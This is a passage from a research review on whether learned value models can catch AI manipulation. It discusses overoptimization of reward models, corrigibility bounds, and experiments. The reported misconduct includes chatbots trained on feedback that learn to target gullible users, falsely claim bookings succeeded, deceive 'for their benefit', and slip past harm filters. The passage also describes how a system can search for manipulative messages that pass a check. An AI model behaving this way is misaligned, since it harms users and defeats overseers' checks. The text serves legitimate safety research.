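- One could identify agents as systems whose goals are easier to predict than the steps they take to reach them. But someone who has been brainwashed into wanting paperclips, and pursues them cleverly, still counts as an agent.
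- One could have the AI avoid large effects on the world, since changing someone's goals tends to have many consequences. But good advice has large effects too.
- Game theory can explain why we hold people responsible for what they do. But it usually takes their goals as given, so it offers little help in judging how people change one another's goals.

These failures are evidence that a definition is hard to find, but they don't prove that none exists. In the comments, Byrnes said the discussion of free will was meant to leave both possibilities open. We can be confident that socks exist without a mathematical definition of a sock, but he thinks we shouldn't have the same confidence about manipulation.

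### Learning the judgements instead

Byrnes then considers an AI that learns people's overall sense of which interactions are good or bad, both in general and for the particular user, and engages only in the good ones. This is very close to a value model. Byrnes sees it as giving up on defining manipulation and relying directly on human judgement, real or simulated, instead.

That seems correct, but it isn't a serious objection to using the approach as a check, since a spam filter sorts messages well enough without a definition of spam. The more serious problem is that an AI adviser can change people's opinion of its influence, whereas a spam filter doesn't usually change its users' opinion of spam.

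Byrnes works on plans for AI with motives loosely inspired by those of human brains, and offers no opinion on language models. He expects such an AI to need some goals about how the world turns out, as well as a wish to respect norms and other people's preferences. He worries that an AI that wanted as much pleasure in the world as possible might try to follow society's norms and still, gradually and unintentionally, shift them towards allowing what it wants.

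The sales assistant could do something similar. Suppose customers currently dislike countdowns but don't mind a note saying the price will rise on Friday. The assistant sends such notes for a year, and customers get used to them. They then no longer mind a note saying the price will rise tonight, and a year later they don't mind a countdown. The company retrains the value model every year, so the model stays accurate and each message passes a check based on customers' judgements at the time. By the end, the model allows countdowns that the original model would have flagged.

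A check on single messages won't catch this, so the designers could also ask the first year's customers, or a model of them, whether they would approve of a series of messages that made them comfortable with countdowns. Byrnes isn't sure how serious the problem is. He can imagine an AI noticing the pattern in its own behaviour and objecting to it, but he can't yet tell whether it would.

### Can people draw a workable line?

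Several commenters on *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* thought Byrnes was asking for too much precision. One agreed that there is no sharp line between manipulation and helpful information, because people don't have well-defined long-term goals. But people can still judge for themselves what counts as manipulation. A user could tell the AI not to do anything they would consider manipulative, and to report borderline cases. They might not get the future they would want most, but they would get one they liked both in advance and when it arrived.

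Another commenter imagined that the AI also wants a world full of pink ponies. It might then win the user over in ways that the user never recognises as manipulation, although an outside observer would. The first commenter replied that an honest AI would have to disclose that it liked ponies and had been presenting possible futures in ways that made ponies look appealing, and the user could tell it to stop. The critic answered that the AI could steer the user away from ever asking, or arrange for someone else to ask.

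They disagreed mainly about what the AI wants. An AI that cares more about following the instruction than about ponies will use all its intelligence to find and report borderline cases, while one that cares more about ponies will look for influences that its user fails to recognise. A value model can't make the AI care about the right thing, but it may give the user a check that doesn't depend on the AI's own reports, as long as the AI can't influence the model as well.

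Someone else complained that people were treating the whole problem as hopeless even though some cases are clear. People consent to therapy and life coaching, which are meant to change them, and can sometimes work out in advance which changes they would be glad of later. Someone replied that quite a few people who agree to coaching or therapy later feel manipulated. They consented because they expected the coach or therapist to help them, and they didn't consent to everything that person might do. The billionaire's request for a lesson on charities likewise doesn't cover every lesson the valet could give.

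There is also an argument that a natural definition must exist, even if nobody has found it. A general intelligence solves large problems by dividing them into smaller ones. Suppose you need to dry a wool jumper in ten minutes so that you can look nice tonight. The part of your mind that works on the drying doesn't solve the problem by making you stop caring how you look. If the parts of an intelligent system routinely overwrote one another's goals like this, it couldn't accomplish anything complicated. So it must have some way for one part to help another without manipulating it, and perhaps this would also work between an AI and a person. Byrnes replied that the mind doesn't really contain separate parts like this, and that the wish to look nice stays in the background and affects every step of the plan. Another participant noted that people sometimes become so absorbed in a subgoal that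 they forget its purpose. As its proponent admits, the argument doesn't show what the definition would be.

### Separating preferences from plans

Max Harms defended the ordinary idea of wanting against Byrnes's criticism. A thermostat controls for a temperature by reducing the gap between the actual temperature and its target, and this doesn't require an uncaused will. Wanting is more complicated, but Harms thought most of the concept could be kept in a similar form. Byrnes agreed that such definitions are possible and overlap with the everyday idea, and said it would be pointless to argue about whether they capture what wanting "really" is.

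Harms's distinction between terminal values and plans, which lets an AI tell someone that a shop is closed, may also help here. Another commenter suggested that separating preferences from plans makes counsel easier to define. If we hold someone's preferences constant, an honest adviser tells them what to expect from each plan, and they pick the one they like best.

This works well for the countdown if we already know that the man wants to save. An honest assistant would tell him that the price is about to rise and that, by his own account, he probably won't use the course. But the distinction between preferences and plans is much the same as the one between R and p, and we can't tell from his behaviour where to draw it. The $80 could be a preference that the countdown served or a fault in his planning that it exploited. The distinction is also less useful for the billionaire, who is asking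 for help with his preferences. Byrnes added that he had no good idea how to give the kind of AI he studies a motive that depends on such an abstract distinction.

One commenter proposed a test that doesn't require settled preferences. It uses a principle from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen about how people should regard their own later opinions:

P_now(A | P_later(A) = x) = x.

The principle is that if you learned you would later be 80% confident in a claim, you should be 80% confident in it now. There are exceptions. You will probably forget what you had for lunch, but that is no reason to doubt it now, and you shouldn't defer to opinions you will hold when drunk or after someone has systematically misled you. The commenter calls a way of changing one's mind "legitimate" if the principle holds for it. A slow but trustworthy way of forming opinions could then serve as the standard for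 training a fast, powerful AI. The AI would learn to predict what people would conclude through the slow process, and would get no credit for conclusions that people reach in ways they don't trust.

Suppose the billionaire is 50% confident that the hospital spends its money well. If he learned that reading its accounts would lower his confidence to 20%, he would presumably lower it to about 20% straight away. But he might stay near 50% if he learned that three hours with a rival charity's fundraiser would have the same effect. A value model could learn this difference without determining which charity he ought to prefer. The commenter expects a full account of legitimacy to be as complex as human values, but a rough model of which sources someone trusts seems more attainable than a model of everything they want. Such a model would help least with the three honest lessons, since the billionaire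 might trust all of them equally.

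## How accurate must the value model be to catch manipulation?

Any value model that developers can build soon will be rough, whether it represents what someone wants or only which sources they trust, so checks for manipulation that rely on it would be unreliable. Armstrong's *The limits of corrigibility* argues that an AI able to judge outcomes properly might as well pursue them directly. By that argument, a model accurate enough to make the checks reliable would also make them redundant.

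### Rejecting an influence and choosing a future

One reply is that vetoing a gross violation takes less knowledge than choosing the best future. Armstrong's own work on partial preferences supports this. *Simple and composite partial preferences* gives examples such as "this painting is better than that one" and "I don't like getting punched". One can elicit such a preference with a "one-step hypothetical", a brief description of a situation that the person imagines and reacts to. Years before the will, someone could have asked the billionaire whether he'd mind an assistant putting the worst pictures of one relative on top of a pile. His answer would have been enough to reject that arrangement, even if nobody knew how he weighed kindness against flattery.

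Dividing the money well is harder because it means combining many preferences. The same post gives a hypothetical in which ten firefighters could enter the burning Notre-Dame to save a relic, with a 10% chance that all of them die. Whether a person thinks they should go in depends on how that person weighs the relic against the lives, which a list of their simple likes and dislikes doesn't include.

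The reply therefore works when one firm, simple objection is enough to condemn an influence. It doesn't help with the three honest lessons about charities, because the billionaire objects to none of them. Armstrong's hardest case is an AI that can convince anyone of anything in a pleasant hour. People can object to that in advance too, for example by ruling out any conversation that would have persuaded them of whichever side the AI had picked. To apply this rule, the AI has to predict what they would have concluded if it had argued the opposite. That is difficult, but it doesn't require knowing which conclusion is better.

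There is also a reason to doubt that a model good enough for a check would be good enough to follow directly. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study a very capable AI that maximises a fixed objective based only on outcomes. They prove that avoiding catastrophe requires an objective containing a minimum amount of information about what its designers want. In simplified notation,

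I(r\*; r̂) ≥ D / p.

- r\* is what the designers really want, and r̂ is the objective they give the AI.
- I(r\*; r̂) is the number of bits of information that r̂ contains about r\*.
- D grows with the number of bits it takes to identify one safe outcome.
- p is the average chance that a capable AI could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, for whichever outcome is easiest to reach.

A small p raises the requirement because the designers don't know which safe outcomes will be achievable, so they have to provide for many. For an AI that maintains a company's software, the paper suggests that describing one outcome might take terabytes, and that the designers might have to describe millions or billions of them.

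Marklund and colleagues also prove that even a few bits can be useful if the AI's capabilities are limited enough. Under a mild condition, some objective containing only those bits will lead such an AI to do better than one that knows nothing about the world or the designers' wishes. A value model could therefore help to restrain an AI even if it were far from safe to maximise, so the check wouldn't be redundant.

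The main theorem assumes that learning how good one outcome is reveals nothing about any other. The paper relaxes this by grouping similar outcomes, and argues that the requirement would probably still be enormous. But people's values have more structure than that. For example, someone who hates one countdown timer will probably hate the next. The terabyte figure is therefore best read as an illustration.

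### Rare manipulation and false alarms

If most messages are harmless, even a fairly accurate check may flag more harmless messages than manipulative ones. In an invented example, an AI drafts 100,000 messages, of which 100 are manipulative. The check catches 95% of the manipulative messages and falsely flags 2% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manipulative | 95 | 5 | 100 |
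| Acceptable | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
| All messages | 2,093 | 97,907 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 2,093 flags (about 4.5%) are correct. The check gives the right verdict on 98% of all messages, but a check that never flagged anything would be right 99.9% of the time. To make half the flags correct, the designers would have to cut the false alarm rate from 2% to about 0.1%. If 10% of the messages were manipulative, 84% of the same check's flags would be correct.

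The harm from a false alarm depends on what the AI does next. Writing another draft takes a little computation, and the new version might be vaguer. Withholding the message could do serious harm, since some of the 1,998 acceptable messages might contain medical or financial news that people need.

The misses look less worrying if the AI writes its messages without taking the check into account, because then only about one in 20,000 of the messages that pass is manipulative.

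### Searching for a message that passes

Now suppose, in a second invented example, that a system is looking for a manipulative message that passes. Each candidate has a 5% chance of passing, independently of the others. If the system tries 60 candidates, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95.

The miss rate is the same as before, yet the system will almost certainly find a message it can use. If the designers reduced the miss rate to 0.1%, the system would need about 3,000 candidates for the same chance of success, which isn't many for a computer.

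The four-step procedure at the start of the report can select manipulative messages that the check wrongly passes, even if the AI isn't trying to beat the check. In that procedure, the AI rewrites a flagged message and checks it again. If its training has rewarded sales, its new drafts may be variations on the same manipulative pitch, and it will stop at the first one that passes.

Real candidates wouldn't be independent. Sixty rewordings of one threat might all fail, which would make the search harder than calculated. But a system that learns from each verdict could find a gap in the value model much faster than one that guesses.

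### What optimisation does to a learned model

The existing model most similar to a value model is a reward model, which developers train on people's choices between pairs of AI responses so that it can score new responses. Researchers have studied what happens when an AI searches hard for responses that a reward model scores highly.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the early measurements. Human judgements were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and trained smaller reward models on its choices. They then generated *n* responses to a prompt, picked the one that the smaller model scored highest, and looked up its gold score. As *n* grew, the gold score rose and then fell. The curve fitted the formula

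R = d(α − βd),

where R is the improvement in the gold score and α and β depend on the smaller model. The quantity d measures how far the selection has moved the AI from its original behaviour (it is the square root of the KL divergence). The improvement is greatest when d = α/2β and has disappeared by d = α/β. The researchers chose this formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

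Later work explains why a good average score doesn't prevent this. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a reward model can have a low error on its data and still produce an AI with large regret, mainly because optimisation changes which situations the AI gets into. It also shows that a small enough average error guarantees low regret, but how small depends on the data. Suppose the model is completely wrong about a type of message that makes up one in a million test messages. This adds only a millionth to the average error, but an AI that learns to send nothing else will be wrong every time.

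The search also tends to find such messages. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes how optimisation can concentrate on the responses that a model overrates most. In practice, these responses are often repetitive, wordy or exaggerated in style.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, calculate how much of the value model each search depends on. If an AI generates 64 responses and picks the one the model scores highest, there is a 47% chance (1 − 0.99⁶⁴) that this response is in the top 1%, by score, of all those it might have written. The result therefore depends heavily on the model's accuracy within that top 1%, even though accuracy there hardly affects the model's average accuracy.

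The effect of searching over more responses depends on how the value model's errors are distributed. If very large errors are extremely rare, as with a normal distribution, an extreme score usually belongs to a good response, and more search keeps helping. If large errors are more common, extreme scores come mostly from errors, and the chosen response is no better than a random one. If the errors vary most for the worst responses, searching can do worse than choosing at random. In one simulation where response quality declined for this reason, the model still ranked responses correctly about 83% of the time.

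That last possibility seems the most relevant to manipulation. People often don't notice when someone has manipulated them, so their answers are probably least reliable for the messages the value model most needs to reject.

Researchers disagree about how common these failures are. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reports a finding that results inevitably improve and then decline for a broad class of methods that select among an AI's responses. Gui and colleagues prove that no decline occurs if higher-scoring responses are never worse on average. When they tested learned reward models on real tasks with verifiable answers, failures at the top of the ranking were rare and all occurred in code generation. But these tests used only 32 responses per prompt, and they warn that no finite set of responses can show that a larger search is safe.

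More data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, conclude that the achievable improvement grows roughly as

√min{log M, K},

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is how far the AI may move from its original behaviour, measured by KL divergence. Once K exceeds log M, further optimisation adds nothing and risks making the AI worse. Going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit on improvement by only about 11%. The result is less discouraging for an AI that just picks the best of *n* drafts, because K then grows with log *n*, so ten times as much data supports about ten times as many drafts. Training the AI against the model can move it much further.

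A model of one person also has far less data to learn from. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Today's models start with more knowledge and may need fewer, but hardly anyone will answer 2,000 questions about how they want to be influenced. A personal value model would therefore have to rely heavily on data from other people.

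None of these experiments tested for manipulation. They also involved an AI that seeks the highest score, whereas a check only requires a message to pass. The results apply quite directly if the AI ranks its drafts by the value model's score. But if it picks whichever passing draft sells the most subscriptions, the errors that matter are manipulative messages that score just above the passing mark, and a test of the highest-scoring messages could miss them.

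### Several models, questions and fewer attempts

One remedy is for the AI to keep several value models that all fit what the person has said and done, and send a message only if it is acceptable under every model. Averaging the models' scores could let one model's mistakenly high score outweigh low scores from the others. Requiring agreement also helps when the data can't settle what someone wants. For the man who may hate countdowns or enjoy them, the AI would leave the countdown out.

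Suppose five models each have the error rates from the first example, and their errors are independent. A manipulative message would pass all five with a probability of 0.05⁵, or about 3 in 10 million. But an acceptable message would have a 9.6% chance of being flagged by at least one model (1 − 0.98⁵). That would produce about 9,600 false alarms in 100,000 messages, and only about 1% of the flags would be correct.

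The errors also won't be independent if the models learned from the same people. If none of those people noticed an influence, their answers won't reflect it, so all five models may approve of it. If 1% of manipulative candidates exploit a gap that the models share, a system has a 95% chance of finding one within about 300 attempts. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) cites evidence from 2023 that combining reward models reduces this kind of exploitation but doesn't eliminate it. More varied models would share fewer errors but disagree more often about harmless messages.

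When the models disagree, the AI could ask the person. In the first example, asking about every flagged message would mean one question per 48 messages, and about 21 out of 22 questions would concern something harmless. People would probably start agreeing without reading. The questions can also influence them. If the valet asks whether he may put Henry's worst pictures on top, he reminds his employer that there are bad pictures of Henry, even if the answer is no.

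It seems better to ask people about kinds of influence in advance, using short hypotheticals about invented people, and to have someone other than the AI choose the questions. The AI could then stay silent in cases the answers don't cover. But silence also has effects, since someone who isn't told that a price is about to rise may pay more.

The simplest remedy is to limit how many drafts the AI may submit. With a limit of three, the chance that a manipulative draft passes falls from 95% to 14%. The limit would rarely block an honest AI if false alarms were independent, because all three drafts would fail only 8 times in a million. They probably wouldn't be, since a message about a frightening diagnosis might be flagged however the AI words it. Those cases could go to a human reviewer.

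A limit on drafts doesn't restrict searching during training. If developers reward an AI for passing the check, it may practise on millions of messages and learn to write manipulative ones that pass on the first attempt. Developers could keep the check out of training, stop training early, or penalise the AI for moving far from its original behaviour. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, such a penalty had much the same effect as stopping early, and didn't improve the gold score the AI could reach for a given amount of change. Marklund and colleagues note that constraining an AI's capabilities limits the good it can do. That loss may be acceptable for an adviser whose ordinary answers are already useful.

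### A bound on the probability of failure

It would be reassuring to have a theorem that turns the accuracy of the learned parts into a limit on the chance of a violation. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, offers one for corrigibility. The framework gives an AI five separate scores, in order of priority:

1. waiting for human approval before acting
2. keeping the off switch working
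3. saying only true things
4. avoiding irreversible effects
5. doing its task.

The weights α₁ to α₅ are far enough apart that doing the task well can't make up for a safety failure. A failure means that the AI acts without approval or shuts itself down, lies, or does something irreversible. For a single round, Nayebi proves that

P(failure) ≤ C(ε_ctrl + 4ε_model).

Here ε_model is the largest error in the learned total score, and ε_ctrl is how far the AI's plan falls short of the best one. C gets smaller as the gaps between the weights widen.

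For example, suppose the weights are 10, 6, 5, 4 and 1, the task score lies between −1 and 1, and every irreversible step receives the full penalty. C is then 1. If the AI plans perfectly and the learned score is never wrong by more than 0.01, the probability of failure is at most 4%. The total score can range from −26 to 16, so an error of 0.01 is about 1/4,000 of that range. If the error could reach 0.25, the bound would be 100%, which is no guarantee.

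The theorem assumes that the error never exceeds a set limit on any possible history, which is difficult to guarantee. The paper's abstract describes the components as learned to a given mean-squared error, which is an average and doesn't limit the largest error. A value model that was wrong about one conversation in a billion could violate the assumption, and no finite set of test conversations could rule this out.

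The version for many rounds is more restrictive still. It assumes that the AI discounts future scores by a factor γ for each round, and that the gaps between the weights exceed a quantity that grows with γ. Taken together, the paper's inequalities can hold only if γ is below 0.1, so the AI must value a point in the next round at less than a tenth of a point now. The bound is also multiplied by

1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γ^(T−1),

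where T is the number of rounds. With γ below 0.1, this is more than 11,000 after five rounds. The theorem may be correct and still say almost nothing about a long conversation unless the errors are minute.

A value model would have trouble meeting these assumptions even for one round, because its error has to be measured against a true score, and a person whose values are unsettled may not have one. Nayebi's framework avoids much of this difficulty by using a small set of safety values instead of a full account of what someone wants, so it doesn't directly cover manipulation by true statements. The stacked photographs are genuine, so the third score would be perfect. Nayebi argues that the fourth score blocks truthful statements that mislead people towards irreversible outcomes. Whether it would stop the valet depends on which effects the designers chose to monitor, and the billionaire can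 in any case rewrite his will while he is alive. Designers could add a value model as a sixth score, but it would have to meet the same worst-case standard.

The 2025 version called the framework "implementable" and suggested how developers might measure each score in current language models. The 2026 version drops that claim and says the results aren't a ready-made solution for these models. It proposes the framework as a guide to what developers should learn to estimate.

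### Errors that accumulate

A bound for one conversation would also not cover a person who talks to an AI every day. Over many conversations, the small errors that worried Wei Dai could "snowball into large amounts of value drift".

How fast this happens depends on whether the errors point the same way. Suppose each conversation shifts the weight that the woman with the budgeting assistant puts on saving by 0.001 from where she would want it to go. After 400 conversations, the weight will typically be off by about 0.02 if the direction is random each time, because the shifts mostly cancel out, but by 0.4 if the direction is always the same. A value model with a consistent bias is therefore much more dangerous than one with random errors of the same size.

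Corrections can limit the drift. If she notices and reverses 1% of the accumulated error in each conversation, the error levels off at about 0.1. Christiano's basin of attraction depends on corrections like these, which stop working if the assistant has also changed her idea of how much she ought to save.

Christiano answered that the AI could follow this reasoning too. If it is trying to help people in the way they want, it can be as conservative as they would be about irreversible commitments and letting their values drift. Dai wasn't sure that being conservative about values would turn out well if other areas of intellectual development were advancing very fast.

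Christiano treated this as a case of a more general problem that he considered especially important, which is that AI may improve faster at tasks with rapid feedback than at tasks without it. Persuasion can provide feedback within minutes, because the AI can observe whether the person agrees. Evidence that someone regrets how an AI changed them might take years to reach a value model, and it will never appear if the person has come to approve of the change.

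## What have experiments found when influence is checked against people's values?

Researchers can simulate people instead of waiting years to learn what real people regret. Because the researchers choose each simulated person's values, they can check whether a learned model of those values is accurate and whether using the model stops a system from changing the values.

### Penalising a recommender for changing its users

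*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll et al., 2022) checks a recommender's influence against the values of simulated users, who pick items from lists of content. Each user's taste is an angle on a circle, and everyone starts near 130°. Over time, users adopt tastes that the recommender seems likely to satisfy. They also choose more predictably when their tastes are near certain angles, which makes them easier to please. A recommender that maximises long-term engagement can therefore increase it by shifting users' tastes toward those angles.

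The researchers trained a neural network on 7,500 sessions of ten choices each. It saw which lists the users received and what they picked, but never their tastes. It learned to infer those tastes and predict how they would change, almost as well as a calculation that knew the exact rules of the simulation. (The researchers did have to tell it how tastes lead to choices, though it still did well when they got this slightly wrong.)

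They then used the network to train two recommenders. One only had to maximise engagement. The other also had to score well by the tastes users had at the start and by the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations. The table shows each recommender's actual scores and the network's estimates of them. A negative score means the items went against the tastes in question.

| Tastes used to score the items | Ordinary recommender: true | Ordinary: estimated | Penalised recommender: true | Penalised: estimated |
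| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Users' tastes at the time | 6.40 | 6.49 | 5.48 | 5.78 |
| Users' tastes at the start | −1.24 | −0.80 | 5.61 | 4.94 |
| Tastes after random recommendations | −1.83 | 1.48 | 4.43 | 4.41 |

The penalty made the recommendations suit the tastes that users had started with, and it reduced engagement by about 14%. But the network's estimates were least accurate for the ordinary recommender, which had changed its users the most. By the third standard, the network estimated that recommender's score at 1.48, when the true score was −1.83.

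The network still ranked the penalised recommender above the ordinary one, which is enough for a company choosing between the two but not for a check that passes or fails one system at a time. If the pass mark on the third standard had been zero, the manipulative recommender would have passed.

This experiment tests whether a learned model can predict how an AI will affect someone, which is the second step of the check. It doesn't test whether people would endorse those effects, because the simulated users had tastes in content but no opinions about how the recommender changed them. The researchers also designed the users so that manipulating them would benefit the recommender.

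Research has since moved from recommenders to chatbots. In a 2024 paper, Carroll and different co-authors wrote that it was unclear whether the 2022 method, or others like it, could prevent harm without unrealistic assumptions. They tested simpler safeguards that didn't model the user's values.

### Learning whom to manipulate

That paper was by Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model whose developer had already trained it to behave safely. In each round, the chatbot talked to simulated users, who were played by other language models and gave it a thumbs up or thumbs down. Training then made the approved responses more likely and the others less so. There were four kinds of conversation:

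- In **therapy**, a user talks about a problem such as a temptation to take drugs.
- In **booking**, a user wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails and the user can't see the error.
- In **advice**, a user is wondering whether to try something harmful for the first time.
- In **politics**, a user asks about a controversial topic in a way that reveals their own view.

When every user rewarded bad behaviour, the chatbot became harmful within a few rounds. In the booking conversations, it learned to claim that the booking had gone through and to talk people out of travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather.

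Most people seeking therapy wouldn't reward a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs, so the researchers also ran a version in which only a few did. The background notes for these users implied they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the notes for the rest described independent people. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage their worst impulses but still gave everyone else appropriate advice. It also learned to do this when the notes didn't indicate who was gullible, because it could use other cues.

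A chatbot that encouraged everybody would have lost the approval of the other 98%, so the highest score came from telling the two groups apart. This targeting also makes the behaviour hard to find. An auditor who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of seeing none with a susceptible user. The chatbot and the original model did not differ on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

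The result complicates the case for a personal value model. A model trained on each user's own ratings would predict that a susceptible user likes being encouraged to take drugs, so it would accept the message. A single model trained on everyone's ratings would be shaped mostly by the 98% and might reject it. A personal model could do better than either if it were trained on what the user says about such encouragement when calm, but Williams and colleagues simulated only the ratings.

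They also had a trained chatbot write out its reasoning before it answered. It almost always justified the harmful answer by appealing to the user's well-being, and it was often willing to deceive people for their supposed benefit. If someone had asked it Christiano's question about what it was trying to achieve, it might well have replied that it was trying to help. The researchers warn that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, so it's hard to know whether that reply would have been a lie.

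### Filtering the training data

The most obvious remedy is to remove the bad examples. Williams and colleagues had a second language model, GPT-4o-mini, read each conversation and veto the harmful ones before the chatbot could learn from them. They tried four versions of the filter:

1. a general instruction to identify harmful behaviour
2. a list of written principles to apply
3. a harm score from 1 to 5, with a veto for anything above 2
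4. the general instruction again, but with the vetoed conversations used as examples of what to avoid.

Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version of the filter was clearly best, and combining their advantages didn't reliably help. In the booking conversations, filtering stopped the chatbot from lying that bookings had succeeded. The chatbot instead learned to steer users away from booking, which the filter was less likely to veto and users would find harder to notice.

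The poor results seem to have had two causes. In the booking and advice conversations, the filter missed much of the subtler manipulation. In the therapy and political conversations, it removed most of the harmful examples, but the chatbot still learned to be harmful from the borderline ones that were left. Presumably each of these leaned slightly toward the rewarded behavior, and training pushed the chatbot further in that direction.

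The researchers also added ordinary safety training. Even when it made up as much as 75% of the data, it did little to reduce the harm in the therapy conversations. But it improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests, so a developer relying on those tests might have thought the problem was solved.

These filters looked for harm in general, without modelling what a particular user valued. They were also part of training, whereas the proposed check would screen finished messages. The experiment therefore most resembles training an AI against a check until it can get past it, and a value model used in the same way would probably have similar trouble. A filter that blocked messages before the user saw them would at least have stopped the most blatant ones.

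All of the users were simulated, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made some of them easy to exploit, so the experiment doesn't measure how many real people reward a chatbot for misleading them. The models were small even for 2024, although larger ones, with up to 27 billion parameters, behaved in much the same way.

### What people approve of in real conversations

Evidence about real people comes from Anthropic's study of its own product, Claude. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 for "situational disempowerment", in which a person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

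One example is someone deciding whether to support a local project that would clear a forest. An AI might convince her that the forest is degraded scrubland, which would distort her beliefs. It might pressure her, without her noticing, into the view that economic needs should come first, which would distort her value judgement. Or she might know the facts and care about the forest, but be short of time and send an official comment the AI wrote that doesn't express her position.

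This definition compares people's judgements and actions with their own values, much as the proposed check would. But a transcript seldom shows what someone values, so the researchers mainly measured the *potential* for distortion, which depends on what the AI and the user do in the conversation. They looked separately for signs that a distortion had actually happened, such as regret or actions based on a false belief.

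| Distortion of | What counts as severe potential | How often severe potential occurred | Signs that distortion happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beliefs | The AI confirms delusions or invents information | 0.076% of conversations | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to the AI | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

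(The last column includes conversations in which the potential was only moderate, so it isn't a share of the column before it.)

Even a rate of 0.076% would amount to 76,000 conversations a day for a chatbot that has 100 million. The rates varied by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

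Potential isn't the same as manipulation, and users often invited the influence. They asked Claude whether they were in the wrong, whether a partner was abusive, or exactly what to text back, and usually accepted the answer. Distorted beliefs mostly came from Claude agreeing too readily with what users already thought, and rarely from outright fabrication. Someone who is happy to have an AI write their messages may lose nothing by it, so a value model would have to identify the people who would mind.

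The researchers examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it got a higher share of thumbs up than average.

In conversations with signs that distortion had happened, people whose beliefs had become distorted still gave more thumbs up than average, while those whose value judgements or actions had been distorted gave far fewer. The lower ratings aren't surprising, because the researchers often recognised a distorted judgement or action by the person's regret. Some people had sent a message that Claude had written for them and then said things like "it wasn't me".

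Sharma and colleagues' only evidence of later disapproval is regret that people expressed in the same conversation. They did not ask anyone to rate a conversation again weeks later, and their evidence omits anyone who regretted something but never told Claude. Most of the people who had adopted conspiracy theories and similar beliefs expressed no regret, as one would expect if influence can itself cause people to approve of it afterwards.

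A value model trained on these ratings could learn to favour the conversations it was meant to flag. The researchers tested something similar with a preference model (another name for a reward model). They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. They then took larger and larger sets of answers to each prompt and picked the one in each set that the preference model scored highest.

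Choosing from more responses made little difference to how often the preference model's top pick was disempowering. On these prompts, the model was hardly better than chance at avoiding such answers, even though Anthropic had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless ones. It didn't prefer disempowering answers either, although the users' ratings would have suggested that it would. The prompts were artificial and the AI grader was inconsistent, which may have hidden a small effect.

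The researchers suggest that AI models that remember a user's values could reduce these distortions. Such a memory would be close to a value model, but they haven't tested this suggestion.

### Do manipulative methods predict the effect?

If the use of manipulative methods reliably indicated which conversations would change people, a check would not need to predict the effect on each person. Akbulut and colleagues tested this with Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 10,101 participants, in nine studies covering public policy, personal finance and health in each of the UK, the US and India.

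In one of the health tasks, participants chose between two invented sleeping tablets. One worked within 20 minutes for most people but left 30% of them groggy the next morning. The other was slower and had few side effects. Participants rated their preference from 0 to 100 before and after discussing the tablets with the AI for at least five exchanges. They could also give up part of their payment for what they believed was a trial supply.

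The AI always had a hidden goal, such as promoting the faster tablet. The researchers told it to use manipulative methods with one group of participants. With a second group, they told it only to pursue the goal, without inventing information or deceiving anyone. A third group read one-sided information cards instead.

The researchers counted eight kinds of manipulative cue in the conversations about public policy: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning other groups, making people doubt their surroundings, making them doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of the AI's responses when it had been told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it hadn't.

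This difference had little effect on the participants. In the policy conversations, both versions of the AI were more effective than the cards on three of the four measures, but they didn't differ significantly from each other. Telling the AI to manipulate made it better at strengthening views people already leaned towards in finance, and better at reversing people's preferences in health. The version that hadn't been told to manipulate was worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing preferences about the supplements.

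Participants were less likely to move towards the AI's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it maligned other groups or made participants doubt their surroundings. These are only correlations, and the researchers tested many without correcting for it. Appeals to fear and guilt may put people off, but the AI may also have used them when a participant was already resisting.

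The number of manipulative methods an AI uses in a conversation is a poor guide to how much the conversation will change someone, so an AI would have to predict that effect separately. The number may still affect whether the person would endorse the influence. Someone might object to an AI trying to frighten them even if the attempt failed, and a value model could learn that.

The results also differed between countries, with statistically significant differences in 22 of 24 comparisons between India and either the UK or the US. This is a reason to be careful about which other people's data is used to model a person's values. But the comparisons only show differences in how people responded, and people who respond differently to an argument may still agree about whether it was fair.

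### Can another model recognise manipulation?

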